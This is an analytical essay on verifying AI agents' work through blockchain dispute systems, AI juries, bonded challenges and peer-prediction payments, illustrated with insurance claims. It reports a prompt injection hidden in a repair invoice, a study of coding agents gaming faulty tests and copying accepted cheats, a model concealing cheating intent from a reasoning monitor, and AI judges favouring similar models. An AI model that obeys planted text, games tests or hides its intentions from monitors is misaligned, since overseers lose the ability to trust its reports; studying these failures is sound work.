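| Complaint | What would settle it | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ran a cheaper model | A rerun or a statistical test | Intersubjective, or objective if Ethereum can execute the disputed step |
| The agent cited a policy clause that does not exist | Reading the policy | Intersubjective, or objective if a program can search the policy's text |
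| The agent wrongly denied a claim | Interpreting the policy | Intersubjective in clear cases, subjective in close ones |
| The agent negotiated a poor price with a repair firm | Knowing what a better negotiator would have achieved | Mostly subjective |
| The operator leaked a claimant's medical file | Evidence that only the claimant may have | Often unobservable |

### Where agreement ends

"Any two reasonable observers would agree" is a demanding test because it requires all reasonable observers to agree. Suppose each of ten insurance adjusters, working independently, has a 95% chance of reaching the usual verdict on a claim. A given pair will agree about 90% of the time, but all ten will agree only about 60% of the time.

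Whether adjusters agree also depends on the evidence. Once somebody points out the plumber's note that the pipe had dripped for months, nearly every adjuster would reject the burst-pipe claim. If the pipe had dripped for only four days, they might disagree about whether that was a slow leak. Nothing else in the file would settle this, because they disagree about what the policy's wording means.

EigenCloud calls such a breakdown "intersubjective collapse" and recommends preventing it with detailed rules that everyone accepts in advance. The rules should specify which information sources count and how to handle borderline cases. For a price feed, the whitepaper suggests a buffer zone that leaves errors between 1% and 5% to the observers' discretion.

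A buffer protects honest operators from disputes over small differences, but it also lets dishonest ones cheat by small amounts. If an insurer never punished overpayments below 10%, an operator could inflate every $10,000 settlement by $900, which is 90 times its fee, without risk.

EigenCloud also wants operators slashed only when malice is proven beyond reasonable doubt. If honest operators run faulty software, they keep their stake and the users bear the loss. Under that standard, the operator whose model overlooked the plumber's note would lose nothing, and the insurer would bear the cost of the wrong payment. The standard suits deliberate fraud, but most complaints about an AI agent will probably concern mistakes.

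### Paying voters to match one another

The usual way to settle a disputed judgement on a blockchain is a vote among people who hold a particular token. UMA, which settles disputes for Polymarket, works roughly as follows:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond.
2. If nobody challenges the answer within a short window, it stands.
3. If somebody does, holders of the UMA token vote. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens that the voter has staked.
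4. Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so that they can't simply copy one another.
5. Voters who sided with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose a small part of their stake.

Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, uses small juries instead. It draws jurors at random, those who stake more tokens are more likely to be drawn, and jurors who vote with the majority collect tokens from those who don't. The losing side can pay to appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one, so a case can go from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and 31. If each juror cost $2, as a check does in the insurance example, those four rounds would cost $112.

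Both systems pay voters for agreeing with the majority because they have no independent record of the truth. If a voter expects the others to answer honestly, an honest answer is also the best guess at what the majority will say. But the same rule also rewards a false answer if voters expect one another to give it.

A large holder can sway a vote directly. A holder with a quarter of the votes wins unless at least two-thirds of the remaining votes go the other way. A random jury weakens this advantage. Someone with a quarter of the stake would control a three-person Kleros jury about 16% of the time and a seven-person jury about 7%.

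Bribery can be surprisingly cheap. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described a bribe in 2015 that costs the briber nothing if it succeeds. Suppose voters earn $2 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. A dishonest operator sets up a contract that pays $3 to everyone who votes "no fault" if "fault" wins. Each voter then faces these payments:

| | Most others vote "fault" | Most others vote "no fault" |
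|---|---|---|
| Voting "fault" pays | $2 | $0 |
| Voting "no fault" pays | $3 | $2 |

Voting "no fault" pays each voter more, however the others vote. If all the voters follow their incentives, "no fault" wins and the operator owes no bribes. With 100 voters, the operator has to lock up only $300 during the vote, compared with the $6,000 it would lose if they upheld the accusation.

Token voters have some reason to judge honestly, because they own the token and its price may fall if they are caught selling verdicts. This deterrent is strongest in large, public cases. A voter with $1 million in tokens would lose $5,000 if a scandal lowered the price by 0.5%, but a false verdict on one household insurance claim probably wouldn't move the price.

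### Three disputed bets

In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. They had traded about $7 million when UMA's voters settled the market as "Yes", although the two countries had not signed a deal. One token holder reportedly cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, around a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its clarification of the rules but refused to refund the losers.

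In another market, people made at least $160 million in trades on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in June in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. The final ruling was "No". Photographs of the clothes were public, so the dispute was over what counts as a suit.

In 2026, UMA's voters decided that an event had not happened, even though the company involved had confirmed it. Traders on a prediction market had bet on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reported that Strategy had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, at an average of $77,135 each. But the company disclosed the sale in a regulatory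 filing on 1 June, after the market's deadline. Traders challenged two proposals to settle the market as "No", which sent the question to UMA's voters.

They chose "No". According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), some UMA holders defended this answer because the announcement had come after the deadline. EtherWorld's *$400M Polymarket Dispute Sparks Crypto Outrage* (2026) reported that supporters thought Polymarket had followed its stated rules, while critics said the result contradicted reality. Published figures for the amount traded range from $60 million during the dispute to almost $400 million. One trader had bet on "Yes" after noticing that the company had moved about $30 million of bitcoin to an exchange wallet, and lost $500,000, according to the headline of DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

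Disputes that reach a vote are the hard or suspicious cases, so these rulings don't prove that UMA's voters are usually wrong. In the Strategy case, agreeing on the facts did not settle the dispute. Both sides accepted that the sale took place in May, but they disagreed about whether the market's rules required the public to know about it by then.

It also shows how a voter might predict how the majority will vote without studying the question. "No" was trading at 89 cents on the dollar during the dispute, so a voter who wanted only to match the others could have looked at the price. In an insurance dispute, voters could use the operator's own decision in the same way. If voters usually uphold settlements, someone who upholds every one without reading the file will usually earn the reward.

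### Splitting the token

A vote offers no protection when most of the voters are dishonest. EigenCloud's answer is to let a minority leave with a new version of the token, in a process called forking. It is meant for cases in which people who have staked EIGEN to provide a service commit an obvious fault together:

1. A challenger's side creates a new version of the staking token.
2. It sets up a contract that gives new tokens to existing holders but excludes the accused operators and the stake behind them.
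3. The challenger burns a deposit of old tokens. It can recover the value only in new ones, so it loses the deposit if people reject the fork.
4. For a fixed period, other holders can lock up their old tokens and claim the same number of new ones. They get the old ones back later.
5. Users, exchanges and services decide which version to accept. If they choose the new one, the accused are left with old tokens that nobody wants.

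Splitting the token doesn't split Ethereum or require the stakers' permission. Even if every staker took part in the fraud, other people could abandon the old token. This is the main advantage over a committee or a token vote, where a dishonest majority can slash the honest minority.

Forking still leaves some decisions to committees. Each service's governing body decides which version of the token to accept as stake. In the first version of the design, another governing body decides which fork backs the ordinary EIGEN token that people trade and lend. Holders who disagree have a limited time to switch to the underlying staking token, and they can do so only if they are paying attention and their tokens aren't locked up elsewhere.

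Forks also impose work on everyone, including people with no connection to the dispute. The whitepaper therefore sets two thresholds, each a share of the total token supply. The minimum slash is the smallest amount that a fork must take from the accused. The minimum commitment is the amount that the challenger must burn. If a fork destroys a share D of the supply, each surviving token represents

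1 / (1 − D)

times as large a share as before. With a 5% slash, that is a gain of about 5.3%, which compensates holders for the trouble of switching. The commitment discourages people from demanding a fork over nothing. EigenCloud gave no values for either threshold, but noted that a high minimum slash would rule out smaller faults and that a high commitment would force challengers to pool their money.

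Any plausible minimums would exclude the insurance example. Suppose all the tokens are worth $500 million, the minimum slash is 1% and the minimum commitment is 0.1%. A fork would have to slash at least $5 million, as much as 5,000 insurance operators' bonds, and the challenger would have to burn $500,000. If the reward for proving one false settlement was still $500, the challenger would need to be 99.9% sure that everyone else would accept the fork.

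An even stricter licence clause in the whitepaper lets people list a new fork in EigenLayer's contracts only if the fork slashes more than half of the tokens staked there. The rules also forbid a new challenge until holders have had time to respond to the last one. If that response period were 60 days, the system could handle about six disputes a year.

The accused stakers keep running the service during this period, so their stake has to exceed everything they could steal before it ends. If they settled 100 insurance claims a day, they could falsify 6,000 in 60 days and gain $30 million.

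EigenCloud calls forking a "last-resort nuclear option" and doesn't propose it for routine disputes. A committee could handle those, and the threat of a fork might discourage it from stealing on a large scale. But nobody would carry out the threat over a $1,000 bond, so the committee could take bribes in small disputes indefinitely unless somebody gathered proof of thousands of bribes.

### Has a fork ever worked?

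There appears to be no public record of an EIGEN fork. CoinDesk's *EigenLayer's 'Intersubjective Forking' Is Objectively Not Done* reported that much of the promised functionality would not be ready when the token launched. EigenCloud said at the time that it still had to settle several parameters, and invited public discussion of them.

People have split blockchains to exclude someone's holdings. In 2020, after a fight over control of the Steem blockchain, much of its community moved to a copy called Hive, which left out the tokens of a company that the entrepreneur Justin Sun had bought. The split was a political rescue of an entire community, and it took far more effort than anyone would spend on an insurance claim.

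The closest test of a token fork comes from Augur, a prediction market whose design influenced EIGEN. When a dispute over a yes-or-no question grows large enough, Augur creates three "universes", one each for "Yes", "No" and "Invalid". Holders move their tokens to the universe they consider truthful. Augur's *Forking Explained* notes that all other unresolved disputes wait until the fork ends and that nobody can dispute the fork's result.

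Augur launched in 2018, but by October 2025 nobody had triggered a fork. Micah Zoltu, a contributor to the project, told Omelchenko (*REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support*) that triggering one generally loses money by design. To start one deliberately, Zoltu therefore collected 200,000 of Augur's tokens from supporters, who would lose them. Triggering a fork required 2.5% of the supply, or about 275,000 tokens. The plan allowed 12 to 20 weeks for the disputes that lead up to a fork, then 60 days for holders to move, so one question would take 21 to 29 weeks.

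The fork went ahead in 2026. The Defiant's promotional article *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets' Biggest Unanswered Question* described it as a live test based on a market about NASA's Artemis II moon mission. CoinGecko's *AUGUR REPV2_YES_1 Price* now lists a token for the "Yes" universe with a supply of 6.5 million, about 60% of the 11 million old tokens listed on CoinMarketCap's *Augur price*.

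The test shows that the software can split a token and that many holders will respond. It also suggests that a large minority may not move in time and would lose their holdings, even though nobody accused them of anything. It is much weaker evidence that a fork produces the correct outcome when someone has a large incentive to prevent it. Zoltu chose a period when Augur had no active markets, partly to avoid disrupting users.

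In theory, the market price should also show which universe people believe in, but CoinGecko recorded only $242 of trading in the "Yes" token in one day, too little for its price to be meaningful.

The token's value also limits how much a fork can protect, because an attacker could buy enough tokens to dominate the outcome. CoinGecko puts the total value of the "Yes" tokens at about $5 million, and a manipulator could gain more than that from a market as large as the one on Strategy's bitcoin. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* reported that a planned design would create and auction new tokens after a fork, so that a manipulator would have to buy control twice.

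### Juries of language models

AI juries replace the human voters with language models. The Internet Court, which its backers announced in autumn 2026, is one example. GenLayer, whose verifiers each consult a model and then vote, builds the jury into a blockchain. Language models seldom produce identical text, so GenLayer lets the author of each contract write an equivalence rule that defines which answers count as the same. A decision has five stages:

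1. The network draws a small group of verifiers and makes one of them the leader.
2. The leader puts the question to its model and posts the answer.
3. The other verifiers apply the equivalence rule. They may answer the question themselves and compare, or only judge whether the leader's answer meets stated criteria.
4. If a majority accepts the answer, it stands provisionally. Otherwise another leader tries.
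5. Anyone who disagrees can post a bond and appeal to a larger group.

For an insurance claim, the rule might require the same decision and a payout within 5%. Exact wording would no longer matter, which would remove most of the innocent mismatches that affect byte-for-byte reruns. But whoever writes the rule now decides how much disagreement to ignore. If they set the tolerance at 10%, a dishonest leader could add nearly $1,000 to a $10,000 payout and still have its answer accepted.

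A jury's answer is more predictable than a single model's. Suppose each of five verifiers independently has an 80% chance of approving a particular claim. A leader proposes an answer, which needs three votes including the leader's, and a new leader tries if it fails. The jury then approves the claim about 96% of the time. This helps if the claim should be approved, but if the models approve 80% of the time because most of them miss the plumber's note, the jury wrongly approves the claim about 96% of the time.

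Five checks at $2 each would cost $10, the operator's entire fee, so an insurer would probably use such a jury only for disputed claims. The parties to a dispute would also write some of the documents the jurors read. A dishonest claimant could hide a sentence in the repair invoice that tells any AI system reading it to approve the payment. A human adjuster would probably notice it and treat it as evidence of fraud, but a model might follow it.

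A fast, cheap jury isn't necessarily accurate. An insurer would want to know how often the jury's verdicts differ from those of experienced adjusters, especially on close claims, which are the most likely to reach the jury. A low average error rate across thousands of routine claims would be little evidence of accuracy on close ones.

### Can a bond make truth the only rational outcome?

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol that they say can verify arbitrary tasks without trust. A bonded operator posts a result, and anyone can challenge it with evidence. A verifier then decides who is right, but the verifier also has a bond, and anyone can challenge the ruling before another verifier. The process continues until a result or ruling survives a challenge window unopposed. Their central condition is

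B > F/Pₑ,

where B is the bond at risk, F is the cost of a challenge and Pₑ is the estimated probability that an error exists. When it holds, they conclude, "truth is the only rational outcome."

The condition ensures that challenging is profitable. If a check costs $2 and the challenger receives the entire $1,000 bond, the condition holds whenever more than 1 result in 500 is false. If the system burns half of the bond, the threshold rises to 1 in 250, which is the cheating rate in the mixed equilibrium with one verifier.

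But because of the verifier's dilemma, the required bond grows as operators become more honest, and if no results are false, no bond is large enough. The condition therefore can't hold under the universal honesty it is supposed to produce. Shi and Joo partly acknowledge this problem when they suggest subsidising challengers to investigate results regardless of expected profit. Those challengers would act as random auditors, and somebody would have to pay them.

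The condition also leaves out what the operator gains by cheating. Shi and Joo conclude that the operator has no reason to cheat because its expected loss, Pₑ × B, exceeds the $2 cost of a challenge. But an operator would compare that loss with the $5,000 prize. Their calculation also changes the meaning of Pₑ from the chance that a result is false to the chance that somebody challenges a false result.

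If 1% of results are false, the condition requires a bond of more than $200, and the $1,000 bond is five times that. But if challengers caught 80% of false results, an operator who cheated would still make an average of $200 per claim (20% of $5,000, less 80% of $1,000). Cheating loses money only if challengers catch more than 83% of false results.

Shi and Joo could reply that somebody will make any challenge that is profitable, so no false result is accepted. But if challengers caught every false result, operators would stop cheating, and challengers would face the verifier's dilemma again because they would earn nothing from checking.

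They also assume that somebody can detect and demonstrate every error at a finite cost, and they limit the protocol to tasks for which this is practical. This excludes many of the judgements a customer would most want checked. In one of their own applications, choosing software tools for an agent, a challenger may object that a selection includes redundant tools or doesn't fit the task, but two competent engineers could easily disagree about either complaint.

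### If the last judge is wrong

In Shi and Joo's protocol, a wrong ruling stands if nobody challenges it in time. They argue that somebody can always profit by challenging a demonstrable error, but they let the cost of a challenge rise with each round of appeal. If it starts at $2 and doubles each round, the tenth challenge costs $1,024, which is more than the operator's bond. Unless the verifiers' bonds grow as well, people will stop appealing before the tenth challenge, whether or not the latest ruling is right.

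Their formula for the whole series of appeals doesn't prevent this. It requires only that the total discounted profit from all rounds be positive, although they write that profit must stay positive at every level. A large profit in an early round could offset losses in later ones, but someone deciding whether to make the tenth challenge cares only about the profit from that one.

More appeals help if each new juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If independent jurors are each right 80% of the time, a jury of three reaches the right verdict in 90% of cases and a jury of seven in 97%. If a misleading clause leaves each juror with only a 40% chance of being right, a jury of three reaches the right verdict in 35% of cases and a jury of seven in 29%.

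At the same error rates, a panel's mistakes cost honest operators as much as a rerun's do. Better hardware can reduce errors in a rerun, but it can't reduce disagreement about what the policy means.

The panel's mistakes can also make it profitable to challenge honest settlements. Suppose a challenger spends $2 on a case, wins $500 if the panel rules against the operator, and loses a $100 bond otherwise. Challenging honest settlements is then profitable on average if the panel wrongly rules against the operator in more than 17% of those cases. The challenger would look for borderline claims, where the panel's error rate is highest.

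A $500 challenger's bond would raise that threshold to just over 50%. But it would also discourage someone who had found a real fraud but only had a 45% chance of convincing the panel. That challenge would earn an average of $168 with the smaller bond and lose an average of $52 with the larger one.

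## Can verifiers be paid for truth that nobody can confirm?

When no program, court or later event will settle whether a verdict was right, it can only be compared with someone else's verdict. UMA pays voters for siding with the majority, and VeriLLM pays verifiers whose results fall into the largest group. These rules reward the expected answer, which is usually true and takes no work to give.

Suppose 1% of insurance settlements are false, and a verifier earns $3 whenever its verdict matches that of a randomly chosen peer who checks carefully and is always right. A careful verifier always matches and keeps $1 after paying $2 for the check. A verifier who approves everything without reading it matches 99% of the time and keeps an average of $2.97 per claim. Only a penalty of more than $197 per mismatch would make checking more profitable. With that penalty, a careful verifier who honestly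 disagreed with the peer on 5% of claims would lose an average of about $7 per claim, before paying for the check.

### Paying for surprising agreement

Peer prediction corrects for how common each answer is. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed it for evaluations of products and sellers. The method uses each rater's report to forecast another rater's report, and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. If the others report honestly, no rater gains by lying, and the designer can scale up the payments to cover the effort of forming an opinion.

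The method works because an honest opinion is evidence about what others will report. Suppose the insurer mixes in enough fake claims that 10% of the total are false. Verifiers who read a file reach the right verdict 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will reject 18% of claims, half of them wrongly. A verifier who has just rejected a claim should expect a careful peer to reject it with a probability of 50%. One who has just approved a claim should expect a rejection only 11% of the time. These payments exploit the difference:

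| | Peer approves | Peer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier approves | +$4.50 | −$20.50 |
| Verifier rejects | −$4.50 | +$20.50 |

If the peer is careful, each course of action earns the following on average, before the cost of the check:

| What the verifier does | Chance that the peer rejects | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or rejects without reading | 18% | $0 |
| Reads, finds nothing, approves | 11% | $1.76 |
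| Reads, finds a fault, rejects | 50% | $8.00 |
| Reads, finds a fault, approves anyway | 50% | −$8.00 |

A verifier that reads every file and reports honestly earns $2.88 per claim, or $0.88 after the cost of the check. If it finds a fault, it does better by rejecting the claim, even though its peer is equally likely to approve or reject it. A flat reward for matching the peer would give the verifier no reason to prefer either answer.

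The incentive weakens as fraud becomes rarer. If only 0.4% of claims were false, the payments would have to be about 23 times as large to have the same effect. An honest verifier could then lose about $500 by approving a claim that its peer rejected.

It is also an equilibrium for every verifier to approve every claim without reading it. Each then collects $4.50 and spends nothing, compared with $0.88 for honest work, and a verifier who rejected a false claim would lose $4.50. A designer could prevent this by basing payments on how often verifiers reject claims, so that matching on an answer everybody gives would earn nothing, but this requires many similar claims. Zhao and colleagues also object that under one method that needs no advance estimate of the cheating rate, a verifier who reversed every verdict would earn as much as an honest one.

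A related method, described in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), can reward minority opinions by giving high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of adjusters reject the burst-pipe claim when the group expected only 10% to, rejecting it scores well even though most adjusters approved it. This suits a claim where a few people have read the second page of the invoice. But the panel must be large enough to estimate both percentages, and 50 checks at $2 each would cost ten times the operator's fee.

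### Planted flags and a scoring table

Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with planted items, which they call flags. Each item is honest, dishonest or marked with one of several kinds of flag, and a verifier reports which it found. Their theorem about the verifier's dilemma no longer applies, because "honest" is not always the right report even when every operator is honest.

The checks can be imperfect. In the basic model, an honest item always looks honest. A verifier finds a flag with a known probability and otherwise sees an honest item. A dishonest item can look like anything, also with known probabilities. From these probabilities and the flag rates, the designer can calculate what each observation implies about a peer's report.

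The designer then needs a table of payments, with one entry for each combination of a verifier's report and its peer's. Let c be the cost of the check and δ a safety margin. The table must satisfy three conditions:

- Checking and reporting the result truthfully earns at least c + δ on average.
- Checking and reporting anything else earns at most c − δ.
- Reporting anything without checking earns at most −δ.

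Each average is a sum of table entries multiplied by known probabilities, so linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, can find the table that minimises the largest payment or fine. Zhao and colleagues prove that a suitable table exists if honest and flagged items never look dishonest and the matrix of beliefs about the peer's report is invertible, which means that each observation carries its own information. With more than two verifiers, each verifier's pay is averaged over its comparisons with all the others.

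Their numerical example uses the model-training protocol from *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. Half of all training stages contain a flag, and the two kinds of flag are equally common. Each verifier examines a random half of the stages, so it finds half of the flags. Payments are measured in multiples of the cost of rerunning one stage, and the safety margin is 0.2.

| Verifier reports | Peer reports honest | Peer reports flag 1 | Peer reports flag 2 | Peer reports dishonest |
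|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +2.096 | −7.164 | −7.164 | −1.076 |
| Flag 1 | −1.542 | +6.473 | −4.457 | −1.238 |
| Flag 2 | −1.542 | −4.457 | +6.473 | −1.238 |
| Dishonest | −2.200 | +5.800 | +5.800 | +7.400 |

A careful peer reports a flag on a quarter of the stages. A verifier that reports "honest" without doing any work therefore averages 0.75 × 2.096 − 0.25 × 7.164, a loss of about 0.22. If it follows the protocol and finds nothing, the chance that the peer reports a flag falls to one-sixth. Reporting "honest" then earns about 0.55, and the work costs 0.33 on average in such cases, which leaves a profit of 0.22. Finding and reporting a flag leaves a profit of 0.47, and finding and reporting a dishonest stage leaves 0.20. All the other options lose money. These results hold as long as fewer than 4.5% of stages are dishonest.

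The guarantee assumes that the other verifiers are honest. If all the verifiers reported "honest" without checking, each would earn 2.10 per stage, more than seven times the average profit from honest work. A program could detect the absence of flags, since a careful verifier would have only about a 1 in 300 chance of finding none in 20 stages. But lazy verifiers could agree in advance on which flags to report.

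The scheme's guarantee holds as long as colluding or malicious verifiers make up no more than δ/2N of the other verifiers, where N is the largest payment or fine in the table. In the example, that is 0.2/14.8, or about 1.4%, so a group would need at least 75 members for the guarantee to hold with even one such verifier. The scheme may tolerate more in practice, because the bound covers the worst case.

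Even that bound assumes that colluders don't pool what they observe. Zhao and colleagues prove that if colluders do pool their observations, payment tables that favour agreement give those who see different things a reason to report the same thing. They suggest that the harm may be limited because at least one colluder has done the work.

The designer must also know the flag rates and how often verifiers detect each kind of fault. Engineers can measure these rates for reruns of a program. How often a verifier will notice a line on the second page of an invoice is much harder to estimate, because it varies from file to file. AI reruns can also make honest work look dishonest, which the existence proof assumes cannot happen. A designer who knew the false-alarm rate could still try to calculate a table, as in the insurance example with its 10% error rate, but only if the false alarms were independent.

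### When verifiers make the same mistakes

Verifiers are independent if, given the truth about a claim, one verifier's mistake does not make another's more likely. If three independent verifiers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Three copies of one model can all miss the same line of the invoice, so they can be wrong together 10% of the time.

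Under the insurance payment table, two copies of a model that always agreed would earn $7.38 per claim instead of $2.88, although they would be no more accurate. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to use the same popular model, even if they never communicated. A verifier whose better model caught a fault that the others missed would lose $4.50 by rejecting the claim and could earn $4.50 by approving it.

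Different models turn out to be much less independent than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of items. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

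k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Its majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%.

Some of these items were ambiguous, so the most common human label may be only one of several reasonable answers. But on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges together were still worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

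Legal questions are closer to interpreting an insurance policy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The vote discarded correct answers because most models had made the same mistake.

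Voting can't help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, so no vote among their answers could score above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a shared failure rate of only about 2%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on just 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake.

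Repeating a check with the same model removes only random errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that one model's repeated estimates on the same question had independent random errors but shared the same bias. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Removing suspected errors in the answer key changed this shared error by only about 5%.

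Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may not be more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

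Shared mistakes also bias AI judges, which accept errors they would have made themselves. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. After controlling for accuracy, they found that all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a larger model from another family 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

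If an insurer's verifiers all use one well-known model, an operator that runs the same model can expect them to overlook its honest mistakes. A dishonest operator could also test a false settlement on that model before posting it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Verifiers built on different models could still become alike if they learned from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of influence among AI coding agents. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

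In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents in teams read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated.

Catching the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who later saw those cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, also cheated. Early warnings worked better. In a test without acceptance labels, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent and two after a second. Once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

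Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The agents were doing the work rather than checking it, and nobody paid them or confiscated a bond. So the results don't show that paid AI verifiers would copy one another's skipped checks.

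If AI verifiers can read past reports and see that empty ones were paid, they may learn that nobody expects a real check. Sealing verdicts until everyone has voted would not prevent this if the verifiers could study the results afterwards. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

An agent trained to win approval may also learn to persuade its verifier whether or not its work is good. Vaid cites earlier research in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. A verifier is therefore safer relying on original documents and on records that the agent can't edit than on the agent's own account.

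### Tying payments back to the truth

Using models from different companies is the easiest remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 open models from five families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the activations. The rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly.

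In the insurance example, if two verifiers each missed 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, 4.2% of false claims would get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 3.3%, while halving each verifier's error rate at the original correlation would reduce it to 2.0%. Accuracy therefore matters more here than variety. Chen found, though, that among equally accurate options, a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model.

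Contradictory questions can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the truth. An insurer could ask a verifier in one session whether the policy covers a burst pipe and in another whether the policy excludes it. If the verifier says yes to both, one of the answers must be wrong. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of models' written answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. The method can't catch two verifiers who consistently give the same wrong interpretation.

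Human spot checks add judgement from outside the group of models. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine AI judges. The insurer would have to include some unanimously approved claims in the spot checks, because mistakes that the AI verifiers share do not show up as disagreements. If an adjuster charged $40 to review a file, reviewing a random 2% of claims would cost an average of 80 cents across all claims.

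Spot checks of ordinary claims would do little to stop a verifier from skipping its checks, however, because so few claims are false. If 1 claim in 250 is false and 2% of claims are spot-checked, the fine for missing a false claim would have to exceed $25,000 to make a $2 check worthwhile for the verifier.

Hidden test cases allow a much smaller fine. Suppose 2% of the claims verifiers receive are old cases with known answers, half of them false. A verifier who approves everything fails a test on 1% of claims, and a careful one with 90% accuracy fails on 0.2%. A fine of just over $250 per failure would make checking the better choice, although the careful verifier would still pay an average of about 50 cents per claim in fines. Verifiers earn nothing for matching each other under this rule, so if they all miss the plumber's note, they all pay the fine. Vaid likewise recommends accepting code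 only after it passes hidden tests.

If the insurer uses old cases, it doesn't have to forge realistic files, but those cases may be in a model's training data, and the model could then pass without reading the file. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions, found signs of such leaks, and repeated the analysis on 414 questions without those signs.

An insurer can also pay verifiers after an investigation or a court settles a case. Suppose a verifier states the probability q that a settlement is false and later receives

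$10 × (1 − (x − q)²),

where x is 1 if the settlement proves false and 0 otherwise. A verifier who believes the probability is 30% earns an average of $7.90 by saying so and $7.00 by saying zero. The formula therefore rewards an honest estimate, even if everyone else disagrees.

This method gives little reward for checking routine claims. If 0.4% of settlements are false, a verifier who always answers 0.4% without reading anything earns $9.96 on average, and one who always knows the truth earns $10. For that 4-cent difference to grow enough to cover a $2 check, the maximum payment would have to be more than $500 instead of $10. The method is more useful for doubtful claims. The insurer would also have to choose at random which of those to investigate, because a false settlement that nobody questions never produces a result to base the payment on.

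Paying verifiers for accuracy removes the reward for sharing each other's mistakes, but it doesn't make their judgements independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An insurer could give verifiers a reason to use unusual models or hire people by paying a bonus for correct verdicts that most other verifiers missed. If an unusual model cost $1 more per claim and caught one additional fault in 500 claims, the bonus would have to exceed $500.
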